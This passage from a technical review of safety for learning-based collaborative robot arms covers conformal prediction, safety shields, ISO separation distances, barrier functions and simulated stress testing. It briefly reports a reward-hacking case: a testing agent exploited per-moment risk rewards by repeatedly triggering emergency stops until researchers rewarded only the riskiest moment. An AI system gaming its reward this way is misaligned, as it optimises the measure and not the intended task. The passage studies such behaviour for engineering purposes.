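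Pereira and Althoff's model contained every position the search found, except some in which the simulated elbow bent too far. In one example, the elbow bent past 175 degrees, although healthy men can bend theirs only to about 146. These exceptions do not count against the arm model, because the muscle simulation ignored collisions between soft tissues and so let the forearm pass into the upper arm.

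The search adds evidence about sudden movements that volunteers might never make in a laboratory, but it was not exhaustive. Stark and colleagues found that simpler random searches, which explored less space overall, reached some positions their main method missed. The result also depends on the muscle simulation. If real muscles can accelerate an arm faster than simulated ones, the two models could both be wrong.

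### Conformal prediction

Over-approximating models make the robot cautious because they allow for a lunge at every moment. Conformal prediction produces smaller prediction sets by accepting a small, stated chance of error. It works with any method of predicting movement, including a neural network whose uncertainty estimates are unreliable.

Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, use it to predict where a person's joints will be over the next 0.4 seconds. A network looks at two seconds of movement and outputs an expected position for each joint, with an estimate σ of its uncertainty. The researchers then run the network on calibration recordings, which it has not trained on, and compute a score for each prediction:

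score = distance between predicted and actual position / σ

For a confidence of 99.99%, they find the threshold α that is at least as large as 99.99% of the scores, with a slight correction for sample size. In use, the predicted set for a joint is a sphere of radius α·σ around its expected position. If α is 5 and σ is 3 centimetres, the radius is 15 centimetres.

The guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate, because a poor network produces large scores and therefore large spheres. But it requires new movements to be exchangeable with the calibration movements, as if they had all been shuffled together and the new one drawn at random. The new score is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it rarely exceeds the threshold. Exchangeability fails if an operator is startled and nobody in the calibration data was.

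Thumm and colleagues calibrated on half of one person's recordings from Human3.6M, a public dataset, and tested on another person's. They removed test data in which a body part moved faster than 2 metres per second, the limit in the ISO standard they used for comparison. For each method, the table gives the typical size of the predicted sets, how often the person left them, and an upper bound, with 99.999% confidence, on dangerous failures per hour.

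| Method | Median volume | Predictions with at least one joint outside | Dangerous failures per hour, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres growing at 2 m/s | 0.686 m³ | 0.29% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, separate threshold for each joint and time step | 0.090 m³ | 1.3% | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, one threshold for the whole prediction | 0.413 m³ | 0.046% | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Network's own uncertainty, uncalibrated | 0.011 m³ | 18% | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

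Calibration helped, and the main conformal method produced sets 7.6 times smaller than the growing spheres. But its 99.99% figure applies to one joint at one moment. A prediction covers 13 joints at 10 time steps, so a miss somewhere in it is much more likely, and about one prediction in 77 had one. The single-threshold version was supposed to miss in at most one prediction per 10,000 but missed in 4.6 per 10,000. The excess could come from a few unusual moments that each counted in several overlapping predictions, or it could mean that the second person moved differently from the first. Thumm and colleagues cite earlier work by other researchers in which sets meant to contain 95% of poses contained 79%.

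Going from missed predictions to dangerous failures requires another assumption. Thumm and colleagues multiply the probability of a prediction failure by the probability that a failure leads to contact, a product of the same form as e·p_uncovered. To estimate the second probability, they replayed the failed predictions at random positions and angles around a simulated robot, with the person always within 10 metres. In 265 billion placements, the main method allowed four dangerous contacts.

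Random placement treats unpredictable movement as unrelated to where the robot is. Kirschner and colleagues' volunteers reacted more often when the arm came close, which is also when a sudden movement is most likely to end in contact. If prediction failures cluster near the robot, the real danger could be much greater than the bound. Thumm and colleagues describe the bound as valid for their test distribution and call for an evaluation on more varied movement. They also assume that a single person stays in view throughout, and leave cases where people enter or exit to future work.

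#### When people respond to the robot

A robot can invalidate its predictions of human movement by acting on them. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) points out that people adjust to what a robot does, so a guarantee calibrated on their earlier behaviour no longer holds when the robot changes its plan. The paper deals with robots moving through crowds, but the same problem arises when an operator learns the arm's rhythm.

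Adaptive conformal prediction collects new data during operation and adjusts the prediction sets. Its guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the sets can miss too often early on. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* instead simulates how people would respond to each new version of the robot's plan and recalculates the sets from the result. This avoids the long adjustment period, but the guarantee depends on whether the simulated people respond as real ones would.

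### Monitoring after installation

Once a robot is at work, its controller can compare each measured position of the operator with the set it predicted a moment earlier, and record every time she was outside it. This gives direct evidence about e in the robot's actual workplace, including the effect of habits that develop over weeks. The York guide recommends documenting and monitoring any variation outside the conditions that the developers assumed. At 500 cycles a shift, six shifts in which the operator never left the predicted set would suggest that e is below 0.001, though the same caution applies about cycles that are not independent.

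The log records only what the sensors detect, so a hand hidden behind the arm may leave the predicted set unnoticed. The log also covers only past shifts, which are weaker evidence about the next one if a new operator joins or the developers retrain the policy.

Some monitors are meant to warn before a prediction fails, by checking whether the input differs from the training data. Thumm and colleagues' monitor could almost perfectly distinguish images of people from images of tigers, and normal movement from movement with its frames shuffled. Yet it filtered out only 2 of the 436 prediction failures in their test, because most of the failures came from movements it rated as similar to the training data. A log of departures also records failures of this kind, but only once the operator is already somewhere the prediction had ruled out.

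## Safety layers that stop the robot whatever the policy has learned

Rewards and realistic simulated people make a robot less likely to hit someone, but its policy may still choose a dangerous action in situations that training didn't cover. Engineers can catch such actions with a safety layer, a program between the policy and the motors that checks each movement before the arm makes it. Thumm and Althoff's version, which they call a safety shield, allows a movement only if the arm could still stop afterwards before a person could reach it. The check is the same however well the policy was trained, even if it picks actions at random.

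### One step of the shield

The policy chooses a new goal (a target angle for every joint) five times a second. The shield runs 250 times a second, so it performs the following steps 50 times for each goal.

1. **Plan the intended step.** The shield plans a path towards the policy's latest goal and takes the next 4 milliseconds of it.
2. **Add a stop.** It appends a braking movement that brings the arm to a standstill along the same path. The braking may be much harsher than normal motion, with joint accelerations of up to 10 radians per second squared instead of 2. A joint turning at its top speed of 2 radians per second then stops in about 0.23 seconds instead of 1.1.
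3. **Predict the person.** From the measured position of each body part, the shield computes the reachable set, which contains every position that part could occupy until the arm is at rest. It assumes that no part moves faster than 2 metres per second.
4. **Predict the arm.** It encloses the planned movement of each link of the arm, including the stop.
5. **Compare the two.** Both predictions consist of capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends. A computer can quickly tell whether two capsules overlap, and the whole check takes half a millisecond on average.
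6. **Move or brake.** If the capsules of arm and person stay apart until standstill, the arm makes the intended step. If they overlap at any moment, it follows the last stop that passed the check.

Suppose the welding arm needs 0.2 seconds to stop and would travel 10 centimetres in that time. A hand moving at 2 metres per second could cover 40 centimetres. If the hand is 60 centimetres away, the areas the arm and hand could reach don't overlap, and the arm carries on. If the hand is 45 centimetres away, they overlap and the arm brakes. It may brake for only a few milliseconds, because a slower arm needs less time to stop and the areas may no longer overlap at the next check. An arm under such a shield therefore tends to slow down as someone comes closer, and can keep working with a person about 20 centimetres away, according to Thumm and colleagues.

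The high checking rate also keeps the arm moving. A shield that ran only once per policy action would have to check that both the next 0.2 seconds of intended movement and the stop after it were safe, and a person's hand can move 40 centimetres in 0.2 seconds, compared with less than 1 centimetre in 4 milliseconds.

### Why the arm always has a safe stop

Thumm and Althoff prove by induction that the arm stays safe for as long as it runs. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. Suppose that at some later step it has a verified stop available. If the next check succeeds, the arm makes the intended step, and the same check has verified a stop it can use when that step ends. If the check fails, the arm follows the stop it already had. Either way, it still has a verified stop at the following step, so the same reasoning applies again.

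When a new check fails, the stop that passed the earlier check remains valid, because that check covered everywhere the person could be until the arm came to rest. The proof does not depend on what the policy has learned or how it was trained.

It does need four assumptions about the world:

- The sensors locate every body part to within a known error.
- No body part moves faster than the speed limit.
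- The arm brakes as planned.
- An arm at rest is safe.

### The protective separation distance

The shield recalculates the necessary gap at every step. For a cell with a fixed safety zone, the designer works it out once, as the protective separation distance. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out the terms given in ISO/TS 15066:

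S = v_h·(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The person approaches at speed v_h during both the reaction time T_r and the stopping time T_s. The robot travels at speed v_r during the reaction time and then covers the stopping distance S_s. The term C allows for how far a person can reach into the zone before the sensors detect them, and Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

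Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the robot moves at 1 metre per second, the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop at constant braking, and the three allowances total 0.15 metres.

| Term | Distance |
|---|---|
| Person's approach, 1.6 × 0.4 | 0.64 m |
| Robot's travel during the reaction, 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Robot's travel while braking, ½ × 1 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
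| Allowances | 0.15 m |
| Total | 1.04 m |

At a human speed of 2 metres per second, the first term rises to 0.80 metres and the total to 1.20 metres. In either case, more than half of the distance comes from the person's assumed movement.

The calculation has since moved into the main robot standard. Hartmann and colleagues locate it in clause 5.14.5 and the binding Annex L of ISO 10218-2:2025, which designers should consult for the exact terms. The two human speeds come from another standard, ISO 13855, whose 2024 edition replaced the 2010 one (BSI's *safety of machinery positioning of safeguards*). Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives 2 metres per second for arms and hands and 1.6 for walking. If the distance calculated with 2 metres per second exceeds half a metre, the designer may use 1.6 instead, as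 long as the result is at least half a metre. The cell in the example could therefore use the shorter distance of 1.04 metres.

Many cells slow the robot before stopping it. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) considers cells in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at full speed when both fields are clear and stops when someone enters the inner one. When someone is in the warning field only, the robot's speed is proportional to their distance from the edge of the inner field. If the fields end at 1 and 2 metres, the robot runs at half speed when a person is 1.5 metres away.

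### Training with and without the shield

Thumm and Althoff ran the two simulated tasks described earlier, each with and without the shield. The person's movements all came from one recording, number 62_01 in Carnegie Mellon University's database. In the first task, the goals were random and the person blocked some of them. In the second, the person stood in the arm's shortest path, so the arm had to go around or wait.

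| | Random goals, no shield | Random goals, shield | Person in the way, no shield | Person in the way, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which the moving arm hit the person | About 20% | None | Almost all at first, about 25% in the second half | None |
| Success at the end of training | About 65% | About 65% | Did not learn to reach the goal | Learned to go around the person |

The arm learned slightly faster without the shield when its goals were random, but it needed the shield to learn when the person was in the way. A collision ended the episode, so the unshielded arm seldom got past the person and had little chance to discover a successful path. The shielded arm stopped, waited and tried something else. Letting the unshielded policy act 50 or 250 times a second did not help it.

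The shielded arm failed to reach about 35% of the random goals. About 25% of episodes ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the way. The other 10% ended in what Thumm and Althoff call safe collisions, in which the person walked into the arm after it had stopped. The shield guarantees that the arm is at rest when they touch, but it may stop the arm in the person's path. A real person would usually see the arm and walk around it. Even so, a safe collision can hurt. With the masses and stiffness used in the first section, a hand that hits a stationary arm at 1 metre per second experiences about 520 newtons, well above the 280-newton limit.

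The absence of dangerous collisions is good evidence that the software does what the proof describes. It is weak evidence that the proof's assumptions hold, because the simulator supplied exact body positions and an arm that braked as planned. Thumm and Althoff left tests on a real robot to future work.

### Reducing the number of stops

Frequent emergency braking is unpleasant for the person beside the arm, wears out the hardware and slows the work. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) looked for ways to make the robot brake less often without weakening the shield.

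The obvious method is to penalise the policy whenever the shield intervenes. In a simulated driving task, a penalty of 0.01 made no difference. With a penalty of 0.1, the policy learned to avoid interventions above all else and performed much worse. This is another form of the freezing problem described in the section on rewards.

Before the arm starts an action, the team's own methods check the whole action followed by a stop, while the shield checks only the next few milliseconds. If the action might cause the shield to intervene, they change it in one of two ways. Proactive replacement tries random alternatives and uses the first that passes the check. Proactive projection keeps the direction of the proposed movement but shortens it to end outside the space the person could reach. If neither finds a usable action, the arm stays where it is. The shield keeps running throughout.

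In simulation, a robot arm had to reach a target near a person whose movements were replayed from recordings. The shield intervened in 2.5% of the policy's steps, or ten times in a full 400-step episode. Replacement and projection both cut this to about 0.25%. Replacement did not reduce performance, and projection reduced it only a little. A constrained learner that penalized interventions, using a multiplier like the λ described earlier, never found a policy that both performed well and triggered fewer interventions. In the driving tasks, however, replacement often failed to find a safe alternative, and projection worked much better.

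The team also ran the policies on a real Schunk arm and reports smoother movements and fewer interventions, but the evidence is a video without measurements. One of the driving tasks revealed a limit of the proof. Standing still was not always safe, because the robot could already be on a button when touching it became forbidden. A cobot has the same problem if it stops while holding a hot workpiece against someone's sleeve.

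### Allowing contact at low energy

A shield that forbids all contact with a moving arm has to stop the arm whenever a hand comes near, even if a touch would be harmless. In 2024, Thumm and colleagues extended this kind of shield into a framework called SARA shield, which lets the arm keep moving within a person's reach if its kinetic energy is too low to injure them.

The framework first uses the reachable sets to check whether a contact is possible, and then whether that contact could clamp a body part. Clamping is impossible if the person cannot reach the table or wall, if the gap between that surface and the arm is wider than the body part, or if every point on the part of the arm involved is moving away from the surface. Each body part has one energy limit for clamping and one for free contact, and both depend on the shape of the tool.

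For a hand, the energy limit with a blunt tool is 0.49 joules, whether or not the hand can recoil. With a sharp edge, the limit is 0.375 joules if the hand can recoil and 0.02 joules if it cannot. In one of the tests, the arm had an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms, so these limits correspond to speeds of about 0.48, 0.42 and 0.10 metres per second. The limits for sharp tools come from experiments on animal skin, which the researchers assume behaves like human skin.

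#### What the stops cost

To compare how much different safety methods slow the robot, the team recorded six people stacking blocks, driving screws, solving a puzzle and assembling parts in the robot's workspace while the robot stood still. They then simulated how far the arm would have moved along a pick-and-place path under each method. The table gives this distance for a blunt tool, as a share of the distance the arm would have covered with no safety layer.

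| Method | Distance covered |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| The 2022 shield, which stops before any contact | 59.2% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% |
| Limit speed by the arm's effective mass, assuming that the person is still | 83.4% |
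| SARA shield | 92.6% |

An arm that covers 59% of the distance an unprotected arm covers needs about 1.7 times as long for the same work. That is a considerable loss, but nobody could responsibly run an unprotected arm next to people. With the 2022 shield, the arm gets almost nine times as much done as with the fixed zone. The test suits methods that work at close range, because someone was in the workspace nearly all the time. The methods would differ less in a cell where the operator spends most of the cycle elsewhere.

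On the real Schunk arm, with a person doing the same tasks, SARA shield covered 93.7% of the distance and the 2022 shield covered 55.9%. These figures are close to the simulated ones, which suggests that recordings made beside a stationary robot did not distort the comparison much.

#### Tests of the energy limits

The team drove the real arm against a force-measuring device that imitates the stiffness of different body parts. They made five measurements for each combination of five body parts and four tool shapes, and none of the 100 exceeded its force limit. The researchers entered the person's position by hand, so the result is direct evidence that the arm stays within the clamping limits when it has the right information about the person.

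In the free-contact tests, the arm struck a pendulum, and the height of the swing showed how much energy the pendulum had received. This energy stayed below the limit throughout. A pendulum receives all of the arm's energy only if the masses match and the impact is perfectly elastic, so a low reading does not prove that the arm's energy was low. At higher speeds the readings fell well below the limit, and the researchers acknowledge that the impacts may not have been elastic.

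SARA shield also assumes that people do not move into a painful contact. It uses the human speed limit to predict where a hand might be, but ignores the hand's speed when it calculates the impact energy. If the arm moves at 0.48 metres per second and the hand comes towards it at 1 metre per second, the impact energy is more than nine times what it would be for a hand at rest. The researchers rate the method based on effective mass as not provably safe because it assumes a stationary person, but their own energy check partly makes the same assumption. The 2022 shield is slower but does not need this assumption, because an arm at rest adds nothing to the impact.

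### Barrier functions and action projection

A control barrier function is a formula h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. The controller may choose any action that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −γ·h,

where γ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary h can shrink quickly. At the boundary it may not shrink at all, so the robot never crosses. The controller usually takes the permitted action closest to the one it wanted, so the arm can swerve or slow down where a simpler system would halt.

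*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) applies this to speed and separation monitoring. Its barrier function h is the smallest distance that the arm and the person would reach if the arm braked now, minus a margin of 25 centimetres. In a simulation lasting 15,000 seconds, a standard monitoring system completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place path, while a simple controller with the barrier function completed 994. The simple controller strayed far from the path to avoid the person, so the team added a second controller that also adjusts the arm's speed and keeps it close to the path. The second controller's average path error was 63% smaller than the first's in simulation and about half as large on a real UR10e arm.

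Much of the gain comes from a less cautious model of human movement. The standard rule assumes that the person is always approaching at 1.6 metres per second. Parma and colleagues instead measure the person's movement and assume that its acceleration stays constant while the arm brakes. With their values for reaction time and braking, an arm approaching at 1 metre per second needs 0.55 seconds to stop, and the standard rule requires a gap of 1.48 metres. If the person's hand is at rest, the barrier function requires only 0.60 metres. But the hand may start to move just as the gap reaches 0.60 metres, and at 1.6 metres per second it would cover 0.88 metres before the arm stopped. The researchers rely on the margin and on updating the prediction 500 times a second to compensate for such errors. Frequent updates let the controller detect the hand's movement sooner, but they do not shorten the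 braking time.

Action projection replaces a dangerous action with the nearest safe one. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*, Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022) compute the reachable set for all available actions at once, exclude the actions that lead into the forbidden region, and pick the remaining action closest to the policy's choice. They argue that a shield that substitutes a fixed fallback may change the action so much that the robot cannot finish its task. They also say barrier functions are hard to construct when obstacles move, rule out many safe states, and do not easily accommodate measurement errors. Reachable sets accommodate these errors easily, because a less certain measurement produces a larger set. For a cobot, the guarantee would still depend on how fast the forbidden region around the person is assumed to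 grow.

### Sensors and brakes

Thumm and colleagues located people with a laboratory motion-tracking system, which few factories have. The shield can work with cameras or laser scanners, but a less accurate sensor makes the reachable sets larger. A position error of 5 centimetres and a delay of 50 milliseconds add 13 centimetres in every direction for a person moving at 1.6 metres per second. Missing someone is much worse, because the shield computes no reachable set for a person it has not detected. Parma and colleagues combined a camera with a radar sensor to double-check the operator's position. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff gave the shield the exact position of every obstacle in their driving tasks, because some obstacles hid others from the simulated sensor. A shield in a factory has no such information, so it has to treat every hidden space as possibly occupied.

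Braking performance changes over a robot's life. If a heavier workpiece lengthens the stop in the worked example from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, the required distance grows from 1.04 to 1.46 metres, mostly because the person has longer to approach. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) lists heat, load, wear and dirty sensors as causes of such changes. In its example, weaker brakes, a reaction 60 milliseconds slower and 10 centimetres more sensing error raise the required distance from about 1.90 to 2.86 metres. A robot that keeps the original distance is then almost a metre too close, even though its software works as designed.

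The calculation therefore needs the longest stopping time the robot can produce in use. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses the longest stopping time measured for walking robots, because their stopping time depends on where they are in their stride. An arm's stopping time depends on its load, speed and pose. Thumm and Althoff assumed that the arm follows its planned path exactly, but the 2024 framework allows for a bounded deviation.

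### The speed limit is a human movement model

The limit on human speed has to cover every movement an operator could make, so it is an over-approximating model in the sense of the previous section. Researchers differ more on this assumption than on any other. The 2022 shield uses 2 metres per second and SARA shield uses 1.6. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* uses 0.8 because its workspace is small. With that paper's other values and constant braking, a limit of 0.8 gives a separation distance of about 35 centimetres, and 1.6 would give about 53.

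SARA shield's assumed human approach speed of 1.6 metres per second is questionable at close range. According to Pilz, the current ISO 13855 lets designers use that speed only for distances of at least half a metre, presumably because someone farther away has to walk as well as reach. SARA shield's arm operates much closer to people than that, where the standard's figure for hands is 2 metres per second.

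CSA Group's *ISO 13855:2010* describes the 2010 standard's approach speeds as proven in practical experience, but notes that the standard does not consider running, jumping or falling. The speeds therefore do not account for an operator who trips towards the arm.

Measurements show that hands can move much faster than 2 metres per second. At the highest elbow accelerations that Pereira and Althoff recorded, a hand 35 centimetres from the elbow reaches 2 metres per second within about 11 milliseconds. Their volunteers were moving as fast as they could, but hands also exceeded 2 metres per second at times during the ordinary activities that Thumm, Frei and colleagues used for testing.

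In the worked example, suppose someone 1.04 metres away lunges at 3 metres per second just as the system detects her. She reaches the arm after about 0.27 seconds, while it is still moving at roughly 0.4 metres per second. Each additional metre per second in the assumed human speed adds 40 centimetres to the required distance, so a limit of 4 metres per second would require a gap of 2 metres, which few shared workbenches could operate with. The lower assumed speeds are a compromise between safety and usefulness, and the proof holds only for people who move no faster than assumed.

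When somebody exceeds the limit, the outcome depends partly on the policy. An arm that has learned to keep well away from people will often be out of reach or moving slowly. Training a policy to keep its distance is therefore worthwhile even with a shield, because it can reduce harm in cases the proof does not cover. Thumm and Althoff's reward contained no penalty for closeness, so training did not directly reward their policy for keeping farther away than the shield required.

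## Finding and counting failures in simulated tests

A safety layer with a correct proof can still fail if an engineer places a sensor where it misses part of the cell or enters a stopping time that is too short. Simulated tests can reveal such mistakes before anyone works beside the robot. They can also help estimate how often the robot will touch someone, but this takes a different kind of test. A tester looking for failures might make the simulated operator lunge at the arm in every run. If half of the lunges end in a collision, she has found a problem, but she still does not know how often the arm will hit a real operator. To estimate that, she has to simulate each kind of movement as often as it occurs in the factory.

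### Choosing what to test

Situation coverage measures how many of the relevant kinds of situation a test campaign has exercised, so 10,000 runs of the same work cycle count as one situation. Lesage and Alexander (2021) built a test method around this idea in *SASSI* and tried it on a simplified version of the CSI:Cobot welding cell.

The method starts with a hazard analysis, for which Lesage and Alexander used systems-theoretic process analysis. Analysts list the accidents to prevent, map who or what controls each part of the cell, and identify when each control action would be unsafe. Moving the arm, for example, is harmless in an empty cell but unsafe when somebody is in its path. The analysis produces a list of hazards, such as a collision, and a list of unsafe control actions that could lead to them.

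The tester then turns each entry into a monitor, a condition that software can check throughout a simulated run. The University of York's simulation guide does this for the hazard of people or objects entering dangerous areas. One instance is an operator standing close to a working welder, which becomes

distance(operator, welder) < 1 m and welder is active.

The simulator must record both the state of the welder and the distance between the person and the robot. The monitor that checks these values ignores any barrier between them, so it will sometimes raise a false alarm, but that is better than missing a dangerous moment. The simulator's time steps must also be short, or a hand could touch the arm and withdraw between two checks.

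A monitor that only answers yes or no cannot show that a run came close to danger. Lesage and Alexander's monitors therefore return a number between 0 and 1. Suppose closeness to the welder scores 1 at any distance up to 1 metre and falls steadily to 0 at 1.5 metres (the 1.5 is invented). Both conditions must hold at the same moment, so each moment gets the lower of the two scores, and the run gets the highest score of any moment:

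score = max over t of min(closeness(t), welder active(t))

A run in which the operator comes within 1.2 metres of the active welder scores 0.6, while one in which she stays 1.4 metres away scores 0.2. A search algorithm can use this difference to move towards more dangerous runs.

The tester also decides what may vary between runs, and over what range. In the welding cell, the tester varied the positions of the arm and the operator, and whether the arm's speed limit was on. Coverage describes which situations the runs included. One measure is the share of hazards and unsafe control actions that occurred at least once. Another splits each monitor's condition into its parts and checks which combinations occurred. For example, "operator near the welder" and "welder active" can each be true or false, which gives four combinations. If the operator approaches the welder only when it is off, the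 tests cover three of them but miss the dangerous one, in which both are true.

Fault injection adds equipment failures to these situations. For instance, the tester can use the randomly opening gripper mentioned earlier to see whether the arm ever moves in a way that would throw the part at someone. Every type of fault multiplies the number of possible tests, so the York guide recommends spending effort on faults in proportion to their likelihood or the severity of the harm. Tests can also include sensor faults. *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (Ghosh and Sow, 2026) uses noisy perception and sensor delays to test safety layers for humanoid robots.

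### Guided and random tests of the welding cell

Lesage and Alexander compared random tests with searches that used the monitors' scores. They monitored three hazards (a collision, excessive speed in a restricted region, and excessive speed close to another object) and two unsafe control actions (moving while something obstructs the cell, and stopping short of the target). A run could score up to 10 points for each hazard and up to 1 for each unsafe control action, for a maximum of 32.

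Six methods each used 1,000 runs, which took about five hours per method on a laptop. One method picked configurations at random. Two searched for the highest or the lowest totals with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects the best configurations and alters them. The other three were versions of a quality-diversity search, which looks for a good example of each of several outcomes.

The guided searches had no real advantage. All six methods triggered all five events, and each covered between 54% and 55% of the possible combinations of two components. Complete coverage was impossible, since the operator cannot be at the bench and the welder at once. Lesage and Alexander point out that their cell was so hazardous that any method could find hazardous events. It had no fence, and the simulator counted even a gentle touch as a collision. The operator also stood still throughout each run,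 so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a guided search would work when it controls a moving person in a well-protected cell.

The tests were more useful for checking the hazard analysis. Lesage and Alexander had expected an unsafe control action to precede every hazard, but many hazards occurred without one. In some runs the operator collided with an arm that was not moving. The analysis had missed these collisions because it did not include the operator's own movement as a control action. The tests also showed that the arm could reach beyond the edge of the cell and hit an operator standing outside.

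### Simulated people who provoke collisions

In adaptive stress testing, a search or reinforcement learning algorithm controls the simulated person and earns more reward the more dangerous the situation becomes. Huck (2024), in *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Human-Robot Systems*, a doctoral thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, calls one version of this risk-guided search. Its typical risk score for a single moment is

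- 0, if the robot is moving slower than a chosen threshold
- e^(−d), if the robot is faster and is at a distance d from the person
- 1 + F/F_max, if the faster robot touches the person with a force F, where F_max is the limit for that part of the body

With d in metres, passing at half a metre scores 0.61, passing at 10 centimetres scores 0.90, and a contact at half the force limit scores 1.5. The reward for a run is the highest score reached at any moment.

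The search algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, arranges the person's possible actions as a branching tree. In most runs it follows branches that have led to high risk, but it occasionally tries others. In Huck's first experiments, the person had 36 combinations of a walking step and an upper-body movement, and could perform up to eight in a row. That allows almost three trillion sequences, and each search could try 320 of them.

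Huck planted a flaw in each of six simulated robot cells. In cell A, a pressure-sensitive mat stopped the robot when someone stood in front of it, but a person could walk around the mat and reach in from the side. In cell B, two robots worked next to each other, and a person could enter through one robot's scanner zone and reach across to the other robot before it stopped. Huck ran ten guided searches and ten random ones in each cell.

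| Cell | Average runs to find the hazard, random | Average runs, guided | Searches that missed it, random | Searches that missed it, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 203.4 | 131.6 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 174.3 | 69.4 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 37.4 | 12.8 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 115.8 | 83.1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 28.5 | 14.9 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 71.1 | 24.6 | 0 | 0 |

Random search missed the hazard in 7 of 60 attempts and guided search in 1 of 60. Those counts are small, but guided search was also faster in all six cells. Its one failure was in cell A, where it converged on reaching in from the right. The robot moves slowly there, so the contact stayed below the force limit, and the search did not find the dangerous collision on the left.

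#### Plausible sequences of work

In these experiments the person could perform any action at any time. Huck then added rules about the order of work, so the person could not, for example, put down a part before picking it up. With 500 runs per search, guided search found more dangerous sequences than random search in two of three new cells. It found fewer in the third, a gearbox assembly station with no safeguards. When Huck added a light curtain to that station and shortened its response time step by step, guided search overtook random search and its lead grew.

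This pattern fits the result from the welding cell. Random tests do well where danger is common because they try many kinds of behaviour, but guided search is more useful where danger is rare, as it should be in a cell with a working safety layer.

Huck also tried analysing a simplified model of each cell before running any simulations. The model represented the order of events but not forces or exact timing. At the gearbox station, the analysis narrowed 366 possible action sequences to 83 suspicious ones, which Huck then simulated in detail. This method found more dangerous sequences than guided or random search in all three cells, but at the gearbox station it missed 11 that the other methods found. In one of them, the worker reached for a part and accidentally pressed the robot's start button with an elbow, which nobody had thought to include in the model. Huck adds that such models are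 difficult to build for systems that contain neural networks, so direct search in simulation may be better for a learned policy.

#### A learner in control of the person

Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, used reinforcement learning to control a person walking near a mobile robot on a simulated factory floor. The learner set the person's turning rate and speed, up to 1.5 metres per second. It caused more collisions than random walking in 24 of 27 comparisons. In one case the person waited for the robot to pass, then stepped into a gap between its laser scanner zones.

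The learner found more collisions than random walking did, but not many more kinds of collision. The researchers sorted the collisions into up to nine types by features such as direction and speed. The learner found more types than random walking in four of the nine combinations of starting position and scanner setting, and fewer in one.

An earlier version of the learner did worse because it received reward for risk at every moment. A collision would have ended the episode and stopped the reward, so the learner made the person step in front of the robot, trigger an emergency stop, walk away so that the robot started again, and repeat this until time ran out. Huck and colleagues fixed this by rewarding only the riskiest moment of each episode.

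An agent trained to find collisions in one workstation may work poorly in another. In *Falsification of Robot Safety Systems using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Andersson and Kara (2021) trained an agent to find collisions around an industrial robot with monitored safety zones. It succeeded in one workstation but did not work on similar ones until they retuned it.

### How to read the results of a search

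A collision found by such a search may depend on behaviour that no real person would show, because the algorithm earns reward for danger whether or not the movements that produce it are likely. It may need thousands of attempts to learn exactly when to step into a scanner gap, while a real worker might do so once by accident or never. Huck left probability out of the risk score because including it would require a representative human movement model that accurately captures how often people behave in each way, and such a model is hard to obtain.

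Someone therefore has to judge each collision. An odd route can still expose a flaw that needs fixing, such as a mat that protects only the front of a cell. Other cases are debatable. Huck and colleagues did not count collisions in which the person walked into a stationary robot or ran into a moving one from behind, because they did not consider these the robot's fault. But if an arm stops in an operator's path, excluding such collisions could hide painful impacts. Stricter rules about what the simulated person may do make the results more plausible, but they can exclude accidents like the one with the elbow.

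A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. In cell A, guided search missed a flaw that Huck had planted in one of ten attempts. If that is the true miss rate, three independent searches would all miss the flaw once in a thousand times. But repetition does not help if the dangerous movement is not among the person's 36 options, or if it takes more than eight steps. In a real cell, nobody knows in advance whether a flaw exists, so a tester who finds nothing cannot tell whether the cell is safe or the search was unable to expose the danger.

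Real people can behave in ways that a simulator does not include. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a four-legged robot played an attack-and-defence game against a person, who used strategies the robot had not encountered in training. When attacking, two of the comparison policies stayed safe in only 30% to 60% of trials, and a third, trained with constrained policy optimization, broke the safety rules in every trial. Operators are not trying to beat their robot, so these rates do not carry over to a factory, but they show how badly a policy can perform when people behave in new ways.

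### The rule of three

To estimate a failure rate, the tester has to stop provoking failures and sample ordinary work. Suppose that each episode has the same probability p of a failure and that the episodes are independent. The probability of N episodes without any failure is then

(1 − p)^N.

If p is large, a long clean run is very unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

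(1 − p)^N = 0.05

N·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/N.

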